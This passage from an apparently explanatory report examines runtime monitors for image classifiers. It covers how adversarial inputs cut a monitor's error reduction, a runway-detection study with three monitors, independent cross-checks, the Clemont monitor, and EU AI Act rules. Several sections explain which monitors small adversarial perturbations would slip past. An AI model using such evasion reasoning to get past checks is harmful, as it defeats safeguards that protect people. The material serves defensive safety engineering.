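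In general, if e is the ordinary error rate, m the monitor's miss rate on ordinary errors, a the share of adversarial inputs and b their chance of acceptance, the factor is approximately

(e + a) / (em + ab).

The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies the share of adversarial inputs.

| Adversarial inputs | Errors per 10,000 inputs | Errors that get through | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
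| None | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 1.09 | 9.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 91 | 1.2 |

If attacks are rare enough, the monitor remains nearly as useful as it would be without them. But a can't be estimated from a test set, because it depends on what people decide to do. An average over all inputs can also hide how concentrated the danger is. If someone puts a misleading sticker on one stop sign, every passing car receives an adversarial input at that junction, where the monitor stops only one error in ten.

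### Whether an untested monitor can do harm

A monitor that can only reject predictions cannot add wrong answers to the classifier's output, but critics can object that it gives an attacker another target. For example, if a car brakes hard at every warning, an attacker could cause it to brake hard on a motorway by triggering false alarms.

The more likely harm comes from overestimating the monitor. In the example, the developer accepted a classifier with one error in 1,000 because the monitor was supposed to reduce the rate to one in 10,000. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, nearly twice that many errors get through. Without the monitor, the developer would have had to improve the classifier or add a different safeguard.

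This objection concerns the safety case more than the monitor. A developer can install the monitor to detect unfamiliar objects, claim only the benefit measured on those objects, and make no claim about protection against attacks. The proofs described earlier don't justify a larger claim unless they cover robustness around images whose labels are known.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

A study of runway detection shows how much several monitors can achieve together under ordinary conditions. Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. They placed three monitors in series:

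1. The position monitor uses the aircraft's location and angles, which other sensors would supply in flight, to check that it is within the normal approach path.
2. The image monitor checks that brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) lie within the usual ranges of the training images.
3. The box monitor checks the detector's activations just before its output.

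| Monitors | Images with an error that gets through | Images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Position and box | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors complement each other well. An error got past them in 10.5% of images, close to the 10.0% expected if each monitor missed errors independently of the others. But together they only halved the errors, and they rejected about two in five of the detector's correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system isn't available often enough for safety-critical use. The box monitor raised the fewest false alarms but missed 80% of the errors, far more than the 10% assumed in the worked example.

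A second test shows that a common-cause failure can occur without an attacker. When Dario and colleagues added strong random noise to the images, the detector got 81.6% of them wrong, and the box monitor caught only about 6% of these errors, compared with 20% on clean images. They explain that monitors tied to a network are sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. The box monitor caught more errors under strong blur (21%) and strong brightening (34%) than under noise. The image monitor caught every error under strong noise, but only because it rejected every image.

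Neither test included adversarial images. A small attack would not affect the position monitor, but that monitor would not detect it either, because the aircraft would still be on a normal approach. The image monitor would probably accept the image too, since a change too small to see may barely change the overall brightness or saturation. Only the box monitor could then detect the attack, so the halving of errors on ordinary images does not predict performance under attack.

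### Checks that do not use the same activations

An independent check can reduce errors more than a better activation monitor can. In the worked example, 1 ordinary error and 0.9 adversarial errors get through for every 10,000 inputs. Adding a second activation monitor with the same miss rates would still leave 0.1 and 0.81, or 0.91 in total, even if its misses within each kind of error were unrelated to the first monitor's. Adding a cruder check that uses another sensor and misses 20% of both kinds would leave 0.2 and 0.18, or 0.38 in total.

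Such checks are hard to build for perception because, as Dario and colleagues point out, tasks like recognising objects in images have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The landing system is easier to check because it calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image, and a developer could compare that position with satellite navigation. An attacker would then have to deceive both systems, although a coarse satellite position would expose only large errors.

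If the second sensor also needs a neural network, an attack on one network may also work on the other. But in Sabour and colleagues' experiments, the second network usually gave a different answer from the first, so comparing the answers would have exposed most of the attacks.

Other monitors check whether an object's size and position are physically plausible, or whether it suddenly vanishes or changes class between video frames. These checks catch attacks that make the output implausible or inconsistent between frames, but they miss a sticker that makes a car misread one plausible sign as another in every frame. Comparing the output with a map that records the sign might catch that error.

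Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, take a different approach. Their monitor, Clemont, stores every input that the classifier has received and the answer it gave. It warns when a new input x′ is close to an earlier input x but gets a different answer:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

This monitor checks whether an image is a slightly changed version of an earlier one that the network classified differently, which an activation monitor cannot do. It returns all the earlier inputs that conflict with the new one so that a person can examine them. The monitor treats the classifier as a black box, so making the classifier's activations look normal doesn't help an attacker.

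Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont with some of the strongest and weakest image classifiers on RobustBench, using sequences that included deliberately altered images. Clemont detected conflicting answers from all of the classifiers, though fewer from the robust ones. It worked with a network of more than 350 million parameters and images of about 150,000 values, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. The largest images required machines with 256 gigabytes of memory.

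The main weakness is that the monitor must have already received a similar input. If an attacker submits only the altered image, the monitor has nothing to compare it with. A developer could load the training images in advance, but this would protect only against altered versions of those images. Even consecutive frames from a moving camera can differ by far more than ε in their pixels. Gupta and colleagues also measure similarity with a second neural network that represents what an image shows. This could help match such frames, but an attacker could target that network as well. Finally, a conflict between the answers for two similar images does not show which answer is wrong.

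### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers accidental faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. One paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The next requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised people to exploit a system's weaknesses. It calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, including adversarial examples, "where appropriate".

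The article doesn't mention runtime monitors or set an acceptable miss rate. An activation monitor could support a claim about faults if the developer has tested it on unfamiliar inputs. Those tests are poor evidence that it detects adversarial examples, so the developer should present results from attacks to support that claim. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those of machine learning research.

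These requirements don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The regulation also defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger them. A monitor installed to stop dangerous errors appears to fit this definition.

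Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many of the vehicles for which engineers have proposed activation monitors. The Act exempts products under the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of its requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists laws on civil aviation security and several kinds of vehicle in that section. For aviation, the 2026 regulation instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules on AI safety components.

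Specialised guidance therefore matters more in these industries. Examples include ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA's 2024 guidance stresses the practical need to monitor for inputs unlike the training data. This supports using activation monitors for their original purpose, but detecting adversarial inputs is a different task.

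The 2026 regulation also treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and satisfies certain conditions in it.

Technical standards could eventually specify how to test a monitor, and a system that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The others are still in development, so developers have to choose and justify their own tests for adversarial inputs.
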